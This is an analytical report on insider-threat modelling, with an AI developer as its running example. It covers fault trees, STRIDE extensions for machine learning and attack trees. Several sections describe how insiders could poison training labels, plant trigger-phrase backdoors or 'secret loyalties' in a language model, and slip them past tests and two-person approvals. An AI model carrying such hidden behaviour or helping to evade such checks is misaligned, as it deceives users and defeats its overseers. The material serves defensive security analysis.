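(Suzy reads the pass-phrase AND Suzy reads the key) OR (Billy reads the pass-phrase AND Billy reads the key)

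If they do it below, the condition becomes:

(Suzy OR Billy reads the pass-phrase) AND (Suzy OR Billy reads the key)

The second version allows every explanation in the first and adds collusion, in which one of them reads the pass-phrase and the other reads the key. Its only drawback for investigators is that it is somewhat more complex.

The next task is to decide whose actions caused the theft. A simple test is whether the theft would still have happened if Suzy hadn't read the key. If Billy had also read both items, it would have, and the same is true with their roles swapped. The test then clears both suspects, although at least one of them must be guilty.

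Ibrahim and colleagues solve this with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of causation, which can handle cases where one cause preempts another. They add a rule that Billy decrypts the key only if Suzy hasn't already done so. Suzy did decrypt it, so Billy did not. The definition lets them hold fixed the fact that Billy did not decrypt the key while they suppose that Suzy had not done so either. In that case, no theft takes place, so Suzy's action counts as a cause.

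The answer depends on whom the added rule ranks as more suspicious. Ibrahim and colleagues set this ranking with a "suspiciousness metric", which can reflect a person's privileges, skill or criminal record. In the first of their two test scenarios, the records showed both Suzy and Billy performing every step. The program named Suzy, the intended answer, but only because the rule already ranked her above Billy. With the ranking reversed, it would have named Billy from the same records. In the second scenario, the records implicated only Billy, and the program named him.

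Suppose the example developer's weights leak on a day when both the training engineer and the evaluator copied them. Ranking the engineer as more suspicious because the role has wider access would treat that access as evidence of guilt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the ranking could instead reflect who arrived first that morning. The times in the audit log would be a fairer basis still, though they would identify an account rather than the person using it.

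A model with eight suspects, based on an industrial partner's attack tree, produced an answer in about three milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle. The practical results are still modest, because the researchers staged both scenarios and entered the evidence from the logs by hand. The method is most useful for making investigators state their assumptions, including which suspect they were already inclined to blame.

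### Evidence from real cases

None of these methods had been tested much on real insiders when it was published. Chinchani and colleagues based some of their scenarios on a study of insider attacks in banking, but used random graphs for their measurements. Two years later, Ha and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet deployed a system based on these graphs.

Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues started instead from 120 real cases, including fraud and intellectual property theft. They broke each case into steps, looked for recurring patterns, and noted which steps a person or a machine could have observed. They then applied the resulting trees to two case studies. Starting from real cases makes the trees less likely to describe attacks nobody would attempt. Two case studies can show that the trees fit real attacks, but they can't show how often honest employees take the same first steps. The example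 developer's engineer, for instance, takes them every night when backing up the weights.

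## Analysing the work process to find what one person can do alone

A company can examine its work process to find which results one person could spoil or leak alone, without having to judge which employees are honest.

In *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis* (2014), Bishop, Conboy and colleagues use methods from safety engineering to find what one person can do alone. They describe a whole process, such as an election, and look for the points where someone inside it could make it fail. Matt Bishop had earlier worked with a different group and helped replace the split between insiders and outsiders with a continuum of access.

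### Activities, artefacts and agents

The process model has three parts. The activities are the steps of the work, including their order, which steps can run at the same time, and what people do when something goes wrong. The artefacts are the things each step uses or produces, such as ballots and tallies. The agents are the people and machines that perform the steps. Data flow diagrams usually leave out the order of the steps and the people who perform them.

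An insider is any agent with access to a restricted artefact that can affect the outcome. A sabotage insider can change something that contributes directly or indirectly to the final result, and an exfiltration insider can read something restricted. Neither definition depends on intent, so a voting machine counts as an insider. A voter doesn't, because the voter only asks another agent to record the vote.

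In the example developer's access table, the data engineer has no access to the weights. But the data engineer can affect the weights indirectly, through the labels, so they are a sabotage insider for every model the company releases.

### Working back from a wrong result

For sabotage, the analysis uses a fault tree whose top event is always a wrong artefact reaching the step that delivers the final result. A program builds the tree from the process model by tracing the artefact back through the process. At each step, it considers whether the step could have produced something wrong or a check could have failed to raise the alarm.

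The program then calculates the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that together are enough to cause the harm. The analyst looks up who performs the step behind each event. A set with one event is a single point of failure. If a set has several events but one agent can perform all the steps, that agent can carry out the attack alone. If no agent can perform them all, several insiders have to collude.

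### Counting votes in Yolo County

Bishop and colleagues tried this on elections in Yolo County, California, after interviewing officials, watching elections and reading the training material for poll workers. When the polls close, each precinct sends its ballots to a central office with a cover sheet listing the number of ballots used. Officials check the numbers, scan the ballots and compare the result with the cover sheet. If the two differ, they rescan the ballots or count them by hand. They then audit a random sample by hand and report the totals to the state.

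The harm was a wrong final total. The program found 12 minimal cut sets, of which the paper prints three:

- A full recount gives a wrong result.
- A second scan gives a wrong tally, and the random audit doesn't report it.
- The first scan gives a wrong tally, and neither the comparison with the cover sheet nor the random audit reports it.

The recount looks like a single point of failure, but the researchers had not broken that step down any further. This finding is a reason to examine the recount more closely and doesn't prove that one official could rig the count.

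The model assigns both steps in the pair to "an election official", and nothing in it prevents the same official from doing both. If the county requires a different official for each step, the two have to collude.

Even then, one person might be enough. The event "the audit doesn't report it" can mean either that an auditor keeps quiet or that an honest audit never looks at the altered ballots. California's audit covers 1% of precincts. If officials choose them at random, someone who alters the tally of a single precinct has about a 99% chance of escaping the audit without anyone's help. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their cut sets don't distinguish these cases, so the number of events in a set doesn't reliably show how many villains the attack needs.

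*Iterative Analysis to Improve Key Properties of Critical Human-Intensive Processes* (Osterweil, Bishop and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same county again and found 125 minimal cut sets. None had only one event, two had two, and the rest had three to six. The count depends on how finely the model divides the work, so it doesn't show that the county had become safer or more dangerous. The sets are more useful for deciding where to add checks. One event, a wrong paper record from the step where a voter fills out a ballot, appears in 18 of the 125. For the smallest sets, the researchers recommend always assigning different officials to the steps.

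The computer calculated the sets in less than a second, but a core team of ten worked on the process model for about six months. Bishop and colleagues recommend the approach for important, long-lived processes. A company that reorganises its training every few months might never finish a process model, but it could still apply the same reasoning by hand to one or two serious harms.

### Rules that hold in every order

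A fault tree shows what happens when people do steps wrongly, while finite-state verification checks whether the process satisfies its own rules when everyone does the steps correctly. It may not, because steps can overlap, repeat or follow an unusual path after an error.

To check the rule that nobody may report the results before the audit, for example, the program tracks three states: "audit not done", "audit done" and "rule broken". It follows every possible sequence of steps through the process model and updates the state after each step. If any sequence leads to "rule broken", the program prints it so the team can see how the process allowed the violation.

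Osterweil and colleagues turned six requirements for California's vote count into nine such rules. The model eventually satisfied all nine, though they usually had to correct the model or the rule several times first. The exercise revealed no fault in the county's real procedure, but it made the researchers and officials spell out how the work was done. The authorities also changed a handbook after the analyses drew their attention to one situation.

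Similar methods can help find exfiltration, which may involve combining artefacts that reveal little separately. In Ohio, anyone could request a list of voters in the order they voted and the time-stamped paper record of votes from the machines. Researchers compared the two and worked out who had voted for whom. The state has since made one of the two records confidential.

Bishop and colleagues added time stamps to their Yolo model, although the county's real paper ballots don't have them. They found that the official who reconciled the numbers received both the list of voters and the ballots, and so could match voters to ballots alone. In a larger process, a program can list which steps might run at the same time and who would then hold both artefacts.

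The example developer could have the same problem. Suppose it keeps customers' conversations with the names removed but the times left in. Anyone who can also open the billing records, which show when each customer used the model, can put many of the names back.

### Hidden behaviour in a released model

Now suppose the developer worries that a released model contains hidden behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice whenever a question includes a certain phrase. The team considers four events:

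| Event | Who normally performs the step |
|---|---|
| D: the labelled data contain altered examples that teach the behaviour | Data engineer |
| W: the saved weights contain the behaviour because someone altered them directly | Training engineer |
| T: the tests miss the behaviour | Evaluator |
| S: someone switches off the signature check and releases a version that never passed | Release engineer |

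The behaviour has to enter the model through D or W and reach customers through T or S. Writing OR as + and AND as ×, the team gets:

(D + W) × (T + S) = DT + DS + WT + WS

Each pair on the right is a minimal cut set. If everyone keeps to their own role, each needs two people. But suppose the company is short of staff and asks the training engineer to write the tests as well:

| Cut set | Separate roles | Training engineer also writes the tests |
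|---|---|---|
| D, T | Data engineer and evaluator | Data engineer and training engineer |
| D, S | Data engineer and release engineer | No change |
| W, T | Training engineer and evaluator | Training engineer alone |
| W, S | Training engineer and release engineer | No change |

The cut sets are the same as before, but the training engineer can now plant the behaviour and leave out of the tests any question that would expose it. The evaluator could run the tests honestly and still report a pass. The company's access table doesn't show this, because writing tests doesn't require new access to any of the four stores.

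Under either arrangement, the security administrator can carry out W and S alone by granting an account permission to change the weights and the release configuration. The protected copy of the audit log would record both grants, but somebody would have to read it before the release.

The pair D and T also has the same weakness as the election audit. The data engineer needs the evaluator's help only if an honest test would have found the behaviour, and whoever plants the behaviour can choose a trigger phrase that no ordinary test is likely to contain. Separating the two roles is still worthwhile because it stops the data engineer from weakening the tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack needs two people.

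### What a second approval adds

Suppose the developer applies a two-person rule to the tests, so that an independent reviewer must approve them. Let A be the event that this reviewer approves tests that miss the behaviour. Wherever T appeared before, the attacker now needs both T and A:

(D + W) × (TA + S) = DTA + DS + WTA + WS

The training engineer who writes the tests can no longer act alone and needs a reviewer who is dishonest or inattentive. The two sets containing S are unchanged, so the release configuration needs a separate rule. The company must also make sure the approvals come from different people, since an administrator who can open accounts could open a second account and approve their own change.

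A third approver would again raise the number of people an attack needs, but Bishop and colleagues note that a large enough group of colluding insiders can defeat any process. They aim to make an attack take more from the insiders than it gives them.

The algebra also shows two ways in which the rule can fail without anyone breaking it. The first is that approval becomes routine. If the reviewer has approved hundreds of harmless changes and now approves everything unread, A always happens, so it drops out of the formula and WTA becomes WT again. The company's records would still show two names on every change. One way to detect this is to submit a faulty test occasionally and see whether the reviewer objects.

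The other is a shared tool. Bishop and colleagues assume that the events under an AND gate are independent, which real approvals may not be. Suppose the evaluator writes the tests again, and the evaluator and a reviewer must both approve each version of the model. Both look at the same summary page instead of the model's answers. Now let T and A stand for their own mistakes, and K for a fault in the page that hides the behaviour. Both approvals fail when:

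(T + K) × (A + K) = TA + K

K alone is enough to make both approvers overlook the behaviour. If each approver misses it one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If the page also hides it from both of them 5% of the time, the chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, about six times as high. These figures are invented, but in general a second approver adds little protection against a fault that misleads both.

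A malicious insider could also cause K on purpose. If the training engineer maintains the summary page, W and K form a cut set that one person can complete. The reviewer should therefore ask the model some questions directly, using a program that the training engineer doesn't control.

### A catalogue for business process diagrams

Few companies can spend six months modelling their work, but many already have diagrams of it. Von der Assen and colleagues, who pointed out the missing two-person rule behind Switzerland's forged Covid certificates, built a tool that searches such diagrams for insider threats. The tool reads diagrams drawn in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard that shows tasks, documents, databases and messages and gives each participant a lane.

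The tool draws on 99 insider threats from five published sources. *Design and Implementation of an Insider Threat Modeling System* (Hochuli, 2024), the bachelor's thesis behind the tool, reports that merging similar threats left 18 groups. The tool links each group to the types of element it could affect. Data deletion, for example, applies to databases, documents, and tasks that a person or program performs in a computer system. The user chooses which security goals matter, loads a diagram, and decides which of the suggested threats are realistic.

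The first trial used a real process from a company that provides IT for Swiss social insurance offices. In it, a clerk handles a request for an insurance number and card. The final report listed seven types of threat across thirteen assets, such as case files, a personal register and the clerk's checks. The company's security manager, his deputy and a process architect reviewed it. Von der Assen and colleagues write that these experts considered all the threats relevant, and that the company had already planned for them. Hochuli reports that only 88.9% of the threats in the same trial were relevant, even counting those the company had already dealt with.

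If the company already knew the listed threats, it may have been well prepared, or the tool may have had little to add. Von der Assen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, noting that the company already required two people for critical decisions, but one trial can't settle the question. Hochuli also doubts that existing controls make a threat irrelevant, because an insider may know how to get around them and probably nobody inspects the logs after every change.

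The experts named three missing threats: injection attacks (in which someone inserts malicious commands into a database query), privilege escalation and social engineering. Hochuli explains that all three were in the catalogue. Injection was hidden inside the "data corruption" group, and the tool had left out the other two because the company hadn't selected accountability and authenticity among its security goals.

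That filter is a serious weakness for insider analysis. The catalogue also lists "misuse of privileges" under accountability, so a company that selects only confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional goals of computer security, will miss the threat that best describes an insider.

The same thing happened in the second trial, on Swiss postal voting. A security engineer who knew nothing about voting systems drew the process from a published description, chose integrity and confidentiality as goals, and used the tool to find threats. The exercise took two hours and produced 16 threats on ten steps. Without the engineer's filtering, it would have produced 52.

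One of the people who wrote the published description then studied the report for 15 minutes. He found all 16 threats highly relevant and agreed with its choice of the most sensitive places, including the rooms where municipalities keep votes before counting them. But the report omitted the destruction of ballots, because the catalogue classes deletion as a threat to availability and the filter had removed it. Von der Assen and colleagues mention that a local election worker destroyed voting material in 2020 and changed the result. They present this as support for the tool, but the tool had identified only the right place, not this threat.

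In both trials, experts judged a list they had been given, which is easier than noticing what is missing from it. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that they can't show how many threats the tool misses. They also criticise the election analysis by Bishop and colleagues for covering only sabotage and exfiltration, and for being only an illustration. The first criticism is fair, but the second is a little harsh, since the later work with the same county led to a change in a handbook.

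The catalogue is much quicker to use, but Hochuli notes that it identifies only single targets, whereas a fault tree can connect several. At the example developer, it would mark both the labelled data and the tests as open to corruption, but it wouldn't reveal that one person could both corrupt the model and write the tests. The developer could select every security goal and use the catalogue to review the whole process in an afternoon, then work out the cut sets by hand for the few harms it fears most.

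## Adding data, models and deployment to STRIDE

STRIDE's standard table treats the example developer's labelled data like any other data store, such as a customer list. But a change to the labelled data can affect the answers that every customer gets, while a change to the list affects only the customers on it.

### When data shape the program

A machine-learning model learns its rules from data, whereas in ordinary software programmers write them. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) point out that an attacker can manipulate the data well before the model goes into service. The tampering may also happen outside a company's control, because companies routinely get training data and pretrained models from third parties.

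An attack on a running model may look like ordinary input. Mauri and Damiani mention specially made glasses and clothes that fool facial recognition cameras. The camera takes an accurate picture and the model misreads it, so the wearer doesn't have to break into the camera or change a file. At the example developer, a customer might word a question so oddly that it gets past a filter. The customer is genuine, has permission to ask, and has sent ordinary text, so the question could pass all three of Microsoft's checks at the trust boundary.

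Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modelling developed around software that has predictable inputs and outputs and fails in fairly stable ways. AI systems break many of those assumptions.

### From assets to threats

Mauri and Damiani designed STRIDE-AI for security staff who have to protect AI systems without being AI experts. A team using it first lists the assets that each stage of the model's life uses or produces, sorted into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. *STRIDE-AI* (2021) concentrates on data, and their 2022 paper adds models and artefacts. Neither paper works through the actors, the category where a data engineer or contractor would presumably appear.

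This is a shortened version of their results for data:

| Stage | Asset | How it can fail | STRIDE threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements | They ignore regulations or the severity of leaks | D |
| Data management | Raw data | The sample doesn't represent the real world | S, I, D, E |
| Model learning | Labelled data | Someone removes examples, adds false ones or changes labels | S, T |
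| Model learning | Validation data | An altered item ends training too early | T, D |
| Model tuning | Augmented data (variations generated from existing examples) | The additions don't fit the original data | T, D |
| Deployment and maintenance | Inferences (the model's outputs) | They carry little useful information | S, T, D, E |
| Maintenance | Held-out test cases | The accuracy score is misleading | T, I, D |

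To find the failures, the team uses failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers first developed for military equipment. For the validation data, the four steps would go roughly like this:

1. **Function:** the data show when the model has started to memorise its training examples, so that training can stop.
2. **Prerequisites:** the labels must be correct.
3. **Defects and effects:** even one altered item may raise the measured error enough to stop training early, leaving a weaker model.
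4. **Threats:** the failure violates integrity and availability, so the team records tampering and denial of service.

Mauri and Damiani supply questions for these steps. One of them, "How could the asset be abused or misused?", is especially useful for insider risk because it also applies to attackers who have permission.

Their definitions of the security properties are less helpful for modelling insider risk. Integrity means that information "cannot be changed or added to by unauthorized third parties". A data engineer who deliberately mislabels examples is neither unauthorised nor a third party, so the definition doesn't cover the attack.

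They define confidentiality more exactly. Let f be a labelled training set, e one of its entries and r a random entry. The developer trains two models:

- F, trained on f
- F′, trained on f − {e} + {r}, which is the same set with e swapped for r

The training set is confidential if someone who watches the model F at work can learn no more about a training example e than they could by watching F′, a model trained without e. If e is a customer's conversation, the model's answers should reveal no more about it than if the model had never seen it. A nearest-neighbour model fails this test. It classifies each new item by copying the label of the most similar training example, so the company has to deploy the training set as part of the model.

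This definition covers leaks through the model's answers. It doesn't cover an evaluator who copies the weights.

### A solar company's training data

Mauri and Damiani tried STRIDE-AI on a system that predicts equipment failures for Light-source, a large European renewable energy company. Sensors at the power stations send readings to a data logger, which signs them. Light-source's platform adds labels to the training examples and sends them to a separate platform, TOREADOR, which trains the model.

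The stream of training examples counts as labelled data, so the analyst considers spoofing and tampering. An attacker could spoof either platform by posing as it to the other. To tamper with the stream, an attacker has two options:

- **Add false readings.** The analyst can cross this out because the loggers sign the genuine ones.
- **Change the labels on genuine readings.** This remains possible because Light-source adds the labels after the loggers have signed the data.

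The people who run Light-source's platform are best placed to change the labels, but Mauri and Damiani instead discuss an attacker who steals a user's password, perhaps by phishing. The company could sign each example again after it is labelled, which would expose later changes. But if an employee had already chosen the wrong label, the company would be signing the wrong label.

They then score the two threats with DREAD, the rating scheme that Shostack criticised for its undefined scales:

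| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |

Both count as medium risks. If the analyst had given tampering a 5 for damage instead of a 7, the two would have tied. Mauri and Damiani accept that these ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use them only as a quick first assessment.

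The most surprising omission is information disclosure, which neither paper lists as a threat to the model itself. The 2021 paper lists tampering and repudiation for the model's parameters. The 2022 paper lists tampering and denial of service for the trained model, giving the example of someone with remote access who switches the model to a slower processor so that its predictions arrive too late. Omitting disclosure may be reasonable for a solar company that uses the model on its own equipment, but the example developer depends on its weights for income. The standard STRIDE table would have brought up this threat, because it includes information disclosure for every data store. The developer should therefore add these assets to the standard table instead of replacing it.

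STRIDE-AI gives little help with the last step, choosing controls. It links each threat to a property that needs protection, but Mauri and Damiani leave the selection of controls out of scope because they found no set of controls designed for machine learning. They suggest distributed ledgers, shared records that no single party can easily rewrite, but a ledger, like an unalterable audit log, would also preserve a wrong label.

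### Roles in a pedestrian detector

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who does the security work. It defines eight roles, including data engineer, data scientist and "SecMLOps engineer", who looks after the model's security in operation. Its case study is a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. The solution architect maps the system's data flows, the data scientist looks for weaknesses specific to machine learning, and the SecMLOps engineer judges how likely each threat is.

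They record the results in a matrix of 16 elements by six types of threat, with a letter for likelihood and a colour for impact in each of the 96 cells. With Microsoft's per-element table, they would ask only 58 questions about the same diagram. One of the extra cells, tampering with the outside source of images, has a high likelihood. The team would probably have found the same threat with Microsoft's table, though, because that table includes tampering with the flow that brings the images in.

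Only six cells are rated as high likelihood. Five concern images from outside, and the sixth is denial of service against the process that runs the detector. The three data stores, where an employee might quietly change something, have no high ratings. No row represents an employee, and the eight roles appear only as defenders. Zhang and colleagues mention insider threats in passing, when they recommend that financial firms separate the people who develop models from those who deploy them.

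They do require two approvals for every new version of the model, one from the data scientist and one from the SecMLOps engineer. But the data scientist also trains, validates and exports the model, so if the data scientist were dishonest, the SecMLOps engineer would be the only independent check. Zhang and colleagues warn that small teams may have to merge roles, which would weaken even this separation.

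In the researchers' experiments, poisoning about 10% of the training data raised the undefended detector's miss rate from 9.9% to 21.7%. With the defences, which included training on deliberately altered images, the miss rate rose only from 11.4% to 12.8%. These results support the defences but provide little evidence about the threat analysis, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves and those attacks were already well known.

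### Treating a model as a software build

Insiders are much more prominent in *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (Dhandapani, 2025). A CI/CD pipeline automatically stores programmers' code, builds and tests the program, saves the result and deploys it as a running product.

Dhandapani lists eleven assets, such as source code, passwords and logs, and seven kinds of attacker. Only one kind of attacker is a member of the public. The others are insiders in general and people with particular kinds of access, such as deployment operators and the administrators who control the source code. The general insider appears in all 15 rows of the threat analysis, and the public attacker appears in four.

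Naming the insider in every row reminds the team to consider insiders, but the team still has to work out which employee could carry out each attack. Some rows make this easy. In one, a developer sends unreviewed code to a branch that goes live automatically. Dhandapani's remedy is to require a review, switch off automatic merging and have someone approve the deployment by hand. In another, someone starts a deployment to the live service without authorisation, and the remedy includes giving deployment rights to different people.

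The analysis does not list training data or weights as assets. The example developer could treat each version of the weights as a finished build by signing it, recording which data and code went into it, and checking the signature and record before release. The record could prove that the training engineer used a particular data set, but not that the labels in it were right.

### Lists of known attacks

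Another way to extend STRIDE is to start from known attacks. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (November 2019), Marshall, Parikh and colleagues added AI-specific threats and mitigations to Microsoft's existing practice. They intended the document as a reference for reviewing the design of products that contain or depend on AI. According to Mauri and Damiani, Microsoft's approach builds on STRIDE, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones, and links the intentional ones to published attacks. It doesn't define the security properties that each asset needs.

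A division by intent separates attacks from accidents, but it does not distinguish employees from outsiders or account for anyone's permissions. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* still recommends the guidance for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data.

An attack library is a catalogue of methods that attackers have used or that researchers have shown to work. It turns a broad word such as "tampering" into something a team can look for. The known attacks that Mauri and Damiani list beside their assets show the difference:

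- An attacker adds random examples until no model trained on the data gives useful answers.
- An attacker changes selected labels to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- An attacker adds particular kinds of items to the held-out tests so that the accuracy score differs from the model's real performance.

Making a model useless, planting a backdoor in it and doctoring its tests are all tampering, but they need different checks. Ordinary tests would probably reveal a useless model, but a backdoored model could pass them. To detect doctored tests, someone has to compare the test questions with the ones customers ask.

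The best-known library of attacks on machine learning began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft announced it with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which credited contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM and Bosch. Microsoft says the matrix follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, so that security analysts don't have to learn a new one. Microsoft and MITRE began by including attacks they had confirmed would work against machine-learning systems in real use.

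The matrix later became MITRE ATLAS. Mauri and Damiani describe its entries as drawing on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. A team using it should check which of these sources supports an entry before treating the attack as common.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes shorter lists of common risks. Microsoft refers readers to one of them for AI agents that can use tools. Dhandapani labels each pipeline threat with a code from the OWASP Top 10, such as A08, but doesn't give the edition. OWASP reorders the list when revising it, so the same code can refer to different weaknesses in different editions.

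In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack suggested naming and versioning threat models for machine learning so that people could discuss them more precisely. The example developer can apply this by recording the edition and date of any list it uses, then checking for new entries at the next review. Another post on the blog warns that lists go out of date quickly and that practitioners should learn why AI threats arise. That advice also suits insider risk, because a library entry describes how an attack works, and the team still has to work out which employees could already carry it out.

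### Do the extensions find more threats?

None of the three STRIDE-based papers compares its method with plain STRIDE.

| Method | Employees as attackers | Permissions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | Not analysed as a separate group | Covers who may use the model | One worked example |
| SecMLOps | Mentioned in a finance example | Recommends access by role as a defence | Tests of defences |
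| STRIDE for build pipelines | Listed for all 15 threats | Groups attackers partly by access, but doesn't list who can read or change each asset | A worked analysis; Dhandapani calls for testing in real organisations |

Contractors get even less attention than employees. Dhandapani defines an insider as an authorised user, a definition that would include a contractor with an account. Mauri and Damiani, like Zhang and colleagues, treat outside suppliers mainly as sources of bad data or models.

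Marshall and colleagues' guidance and the attack libraries are reference material, so their value depends on how a team uses them. A fair test would have two groups analyse the same AI system, one using plain STRIDE and the other using an extension, and count the real threats each group missed. The test would have to include threats from staff and use more participants than the earlier student experiments, which mostly found no significant difference between STRIDE's two variants.

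### Three cells for the example developer

The developer in the example can still use the added assets to ask better questions. The table below shows one reworked type of threat for each of three stores.

| Store and threat | Standard question | Added questions | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data: tampering | Could someone alter the data? | Could the data engineer choose wrong labels before the company signs the batch? Could the same person alter the validation data? | A colleague relabels a random sample, and the evaluator keeps the validation data |
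| Weights: information disclosure | Could someone read the file? | Could the evaluator copy it with an ordinary account? Could a customer learn about the training data from the answers? | The evaluator tests the model through a program that doesn't hand over the file, and the team tests whether answers reveal training examples |
| Release configuration: tampering | Could someone alter the settings? | Could the release engineer choose an old version that passed a weaker test, or switch off a filter? | A second person approves both the version and the filters |

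Asking about old versions shows that the signature check on test results is not enough. An old version still has its valid signature, so the release engineer could put it back into service without forging anything.

Relabelling a sample also has limits. Suppose the data engineer changes 20 labels in a batch of 10,000, and a colleague relabels 200 items chosen at random. Even if the colleague notices every wrong label in the sample, the chance that it contains none of the altered ones is about:

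0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The change would therefore go unnoticed about two times in three. Relabelling 1,000 items would reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, but would take five times as much work. These numbers are invented. Whether 20 labels could do any harm depends on the attack.

### Does STRIDE fit machine learning?

Zhang and colleagues argue that security analysis of large language models must go beyond traditional STRIDE. They want teams to trace a prompt from the user's input, through any template the company adds, to the model's response, and look for places where someone could insert malicious instructions. A data flow diagram may show this whole path as a single arrow carrying text.

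The opposing view is that these are familiar threats to new assets. Data poisoning is tampering with training data, and recovering training examples from a model's answers is information disclosure. Mauri and Damiani are close to this view, since they keep all six threat types and adapt the security properties behind them.

Most attacks fit a STRIDE category, but the choice of category can seem arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues discuss images altered to fool the detector under both spoofing and tampering. They write that these images pose a high risk to the running detector, yet in their matrix they rate that process medium for tampering and high for denial of service. Mauri and Damiani place similar attacks under raw data, for which they list four types of threat but not tampering. They also classify defective requirements as a denial-of-service threat.

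As with ordinary software, it matters little if analysts put the same threat in different STRIDE categories, as long as they list it. Thinking of the threat is harder. An analyst needs some knowledge of how models are trained to imagine an authorised colleague changing a few training labels so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase.

The critics are therefore right that STRIDE's six categories don't help analysts think of enough attacks, even though the categories can describe most of them afterwards. Lists of assets, failures and known attacks can prompt analysts to consider more, so extending STRIDE makes more sense than abandoning it.

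For insider risk, the definition of integrity also has to change. If it forbids only changes by unauthorised third parties, a dishonest data engineer cannot violate it, however many assets the team lists. The example developer could instead require that nobody be able to change the data, weights or release settings without a check by someone else. The team would then have to ask whether each member of staff, including those whose job is to make these changes, could make them unchecked.

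## Insiders who alter training data, models or running systems

A sabotage tree is an attack tree with a wrong result at its root instead of a theft. It can show where one person at the example developer could change the data, the weights or the release settings without anyone else checking.

### Three branches

The root of the developer's attack tree is "the service gives answers that nobody approved". Suppose the release configuration also holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation.

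- **The service gives answers that nobody approved (OR)**
  - **Data (AND)**
    - Put altered examples into the labelled data
    - Get them past the data checks
    - The tests miss the effect on the model
  - **Training job (AND)**
    - Change the training program, its settings or the saved weights
    - Nobody compares the job with the one the team approved
    - The tests miss the effect on the model
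  - **Release configuration (AND)**
    - Change the version, the filters or the system prompt
    - The change goes live without a second person's approval

| Branch | Who can make the change | What this person knows that an outsider doesn't | Checks the company has or could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data engineer | How the filters work and how many labels a colleague rechecks | Relabelling a random sample, separate validation data, the tests |
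| Training job | Training engineer | Which failures the team treats as normal | A signed record of the code and data behind each version, the tests |
| Release configuration | Release engineer | Which settings the tests never covered and when nobody is watching | Signed test results, a second approval |

In STRIDE, all three branches are tampering, but a different person controls each one, and the security administrator can open all three.

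The tree also shows a gap in the company's access table, which covers four stores but not the training program or its settings. Someone who can edit that program can change the weights without opening the weights store. Training jobs sometimes fail for innocent reasons, such as faulty hardware, and the training engineer knows which failures colleagues would accept without investigating.

An employee who only wants to waste the company's money doesn't need to get past the tests, because a failed run has already used up the computing time. That goal therefore needs a separate attack tree.

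The release branch is the shortest because the change comes after the tests. The change takes effect immediately and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

### Public text and private examples

Developers first train a language model on mostly public text (pre-training), then on chosen examples and people's ratings (post-training). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard poisoning the data at these two stages as the main way to tamper with a model, and argue that each stage suits a different attacker.

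Outsiders can poison pre-training data by publishing text on the web, without access to the company. But they can't control whether the company collects the text, whether it survives filtering or whether it influences the model as intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. As an example, they cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code that DeepSeek's R1 model later learned from. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

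Post-training data are mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to alter them. An insider can also study the company's filters and prepare examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet these data less strictly, because companies expect attacks through the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. The argument about access is strong, but the one about vetting is only a plausible guess, since Banerjee and Aarne give no evidence of what companies check.

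People outside a company may also be able to influence post-training. If the company trains on users' ratings, a group of customers could give bad answers a "thumbs up". Companies also buy data from suppliers, whose workers may have more influence over the examples than most of the company's own employees.

### Spoiled models and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" only for attacks that make a model less capable or less efficient. They call it "model subversion" when an attacker makes the model serve the attacker's interests. Both are sabotage in the broader sense that Bishop and colleagues use, but only the first is likely to show up in ordinary performance tests.

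The simplest form of subversion is a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which someone has made a model advance a hidden party's interests while it appears to work normally.

Suppose the example developer's training engineer owns shares in an accounting software company. A backdoor might make the model recommend that company's product whenever a question contains a certain phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would favour the company in whatever way suited the conversation, so testers could not expose the loyalty by finding one phrase. The model might praise the company's product in one answer and exaggerate a rival's faults in another.

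*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which a model's loyalty appears only under a private condition. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about a model that plans on behalf of whoever it secretly serves in any situation. They thought that models at the time of writing lacked this ability but might soon gain it.

They rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt such attacks and nation-states as the most likely, although a state could recruit an employee. They also single out executives, who can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. The example developer's access table has no row for its chief executive. Adding one with "none" in every column would be misleading, because the chief executive could tell the training engineer to make an exception, so the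 team should ask who can order a change as well as who can make it.

### How few documents can create a backdoor

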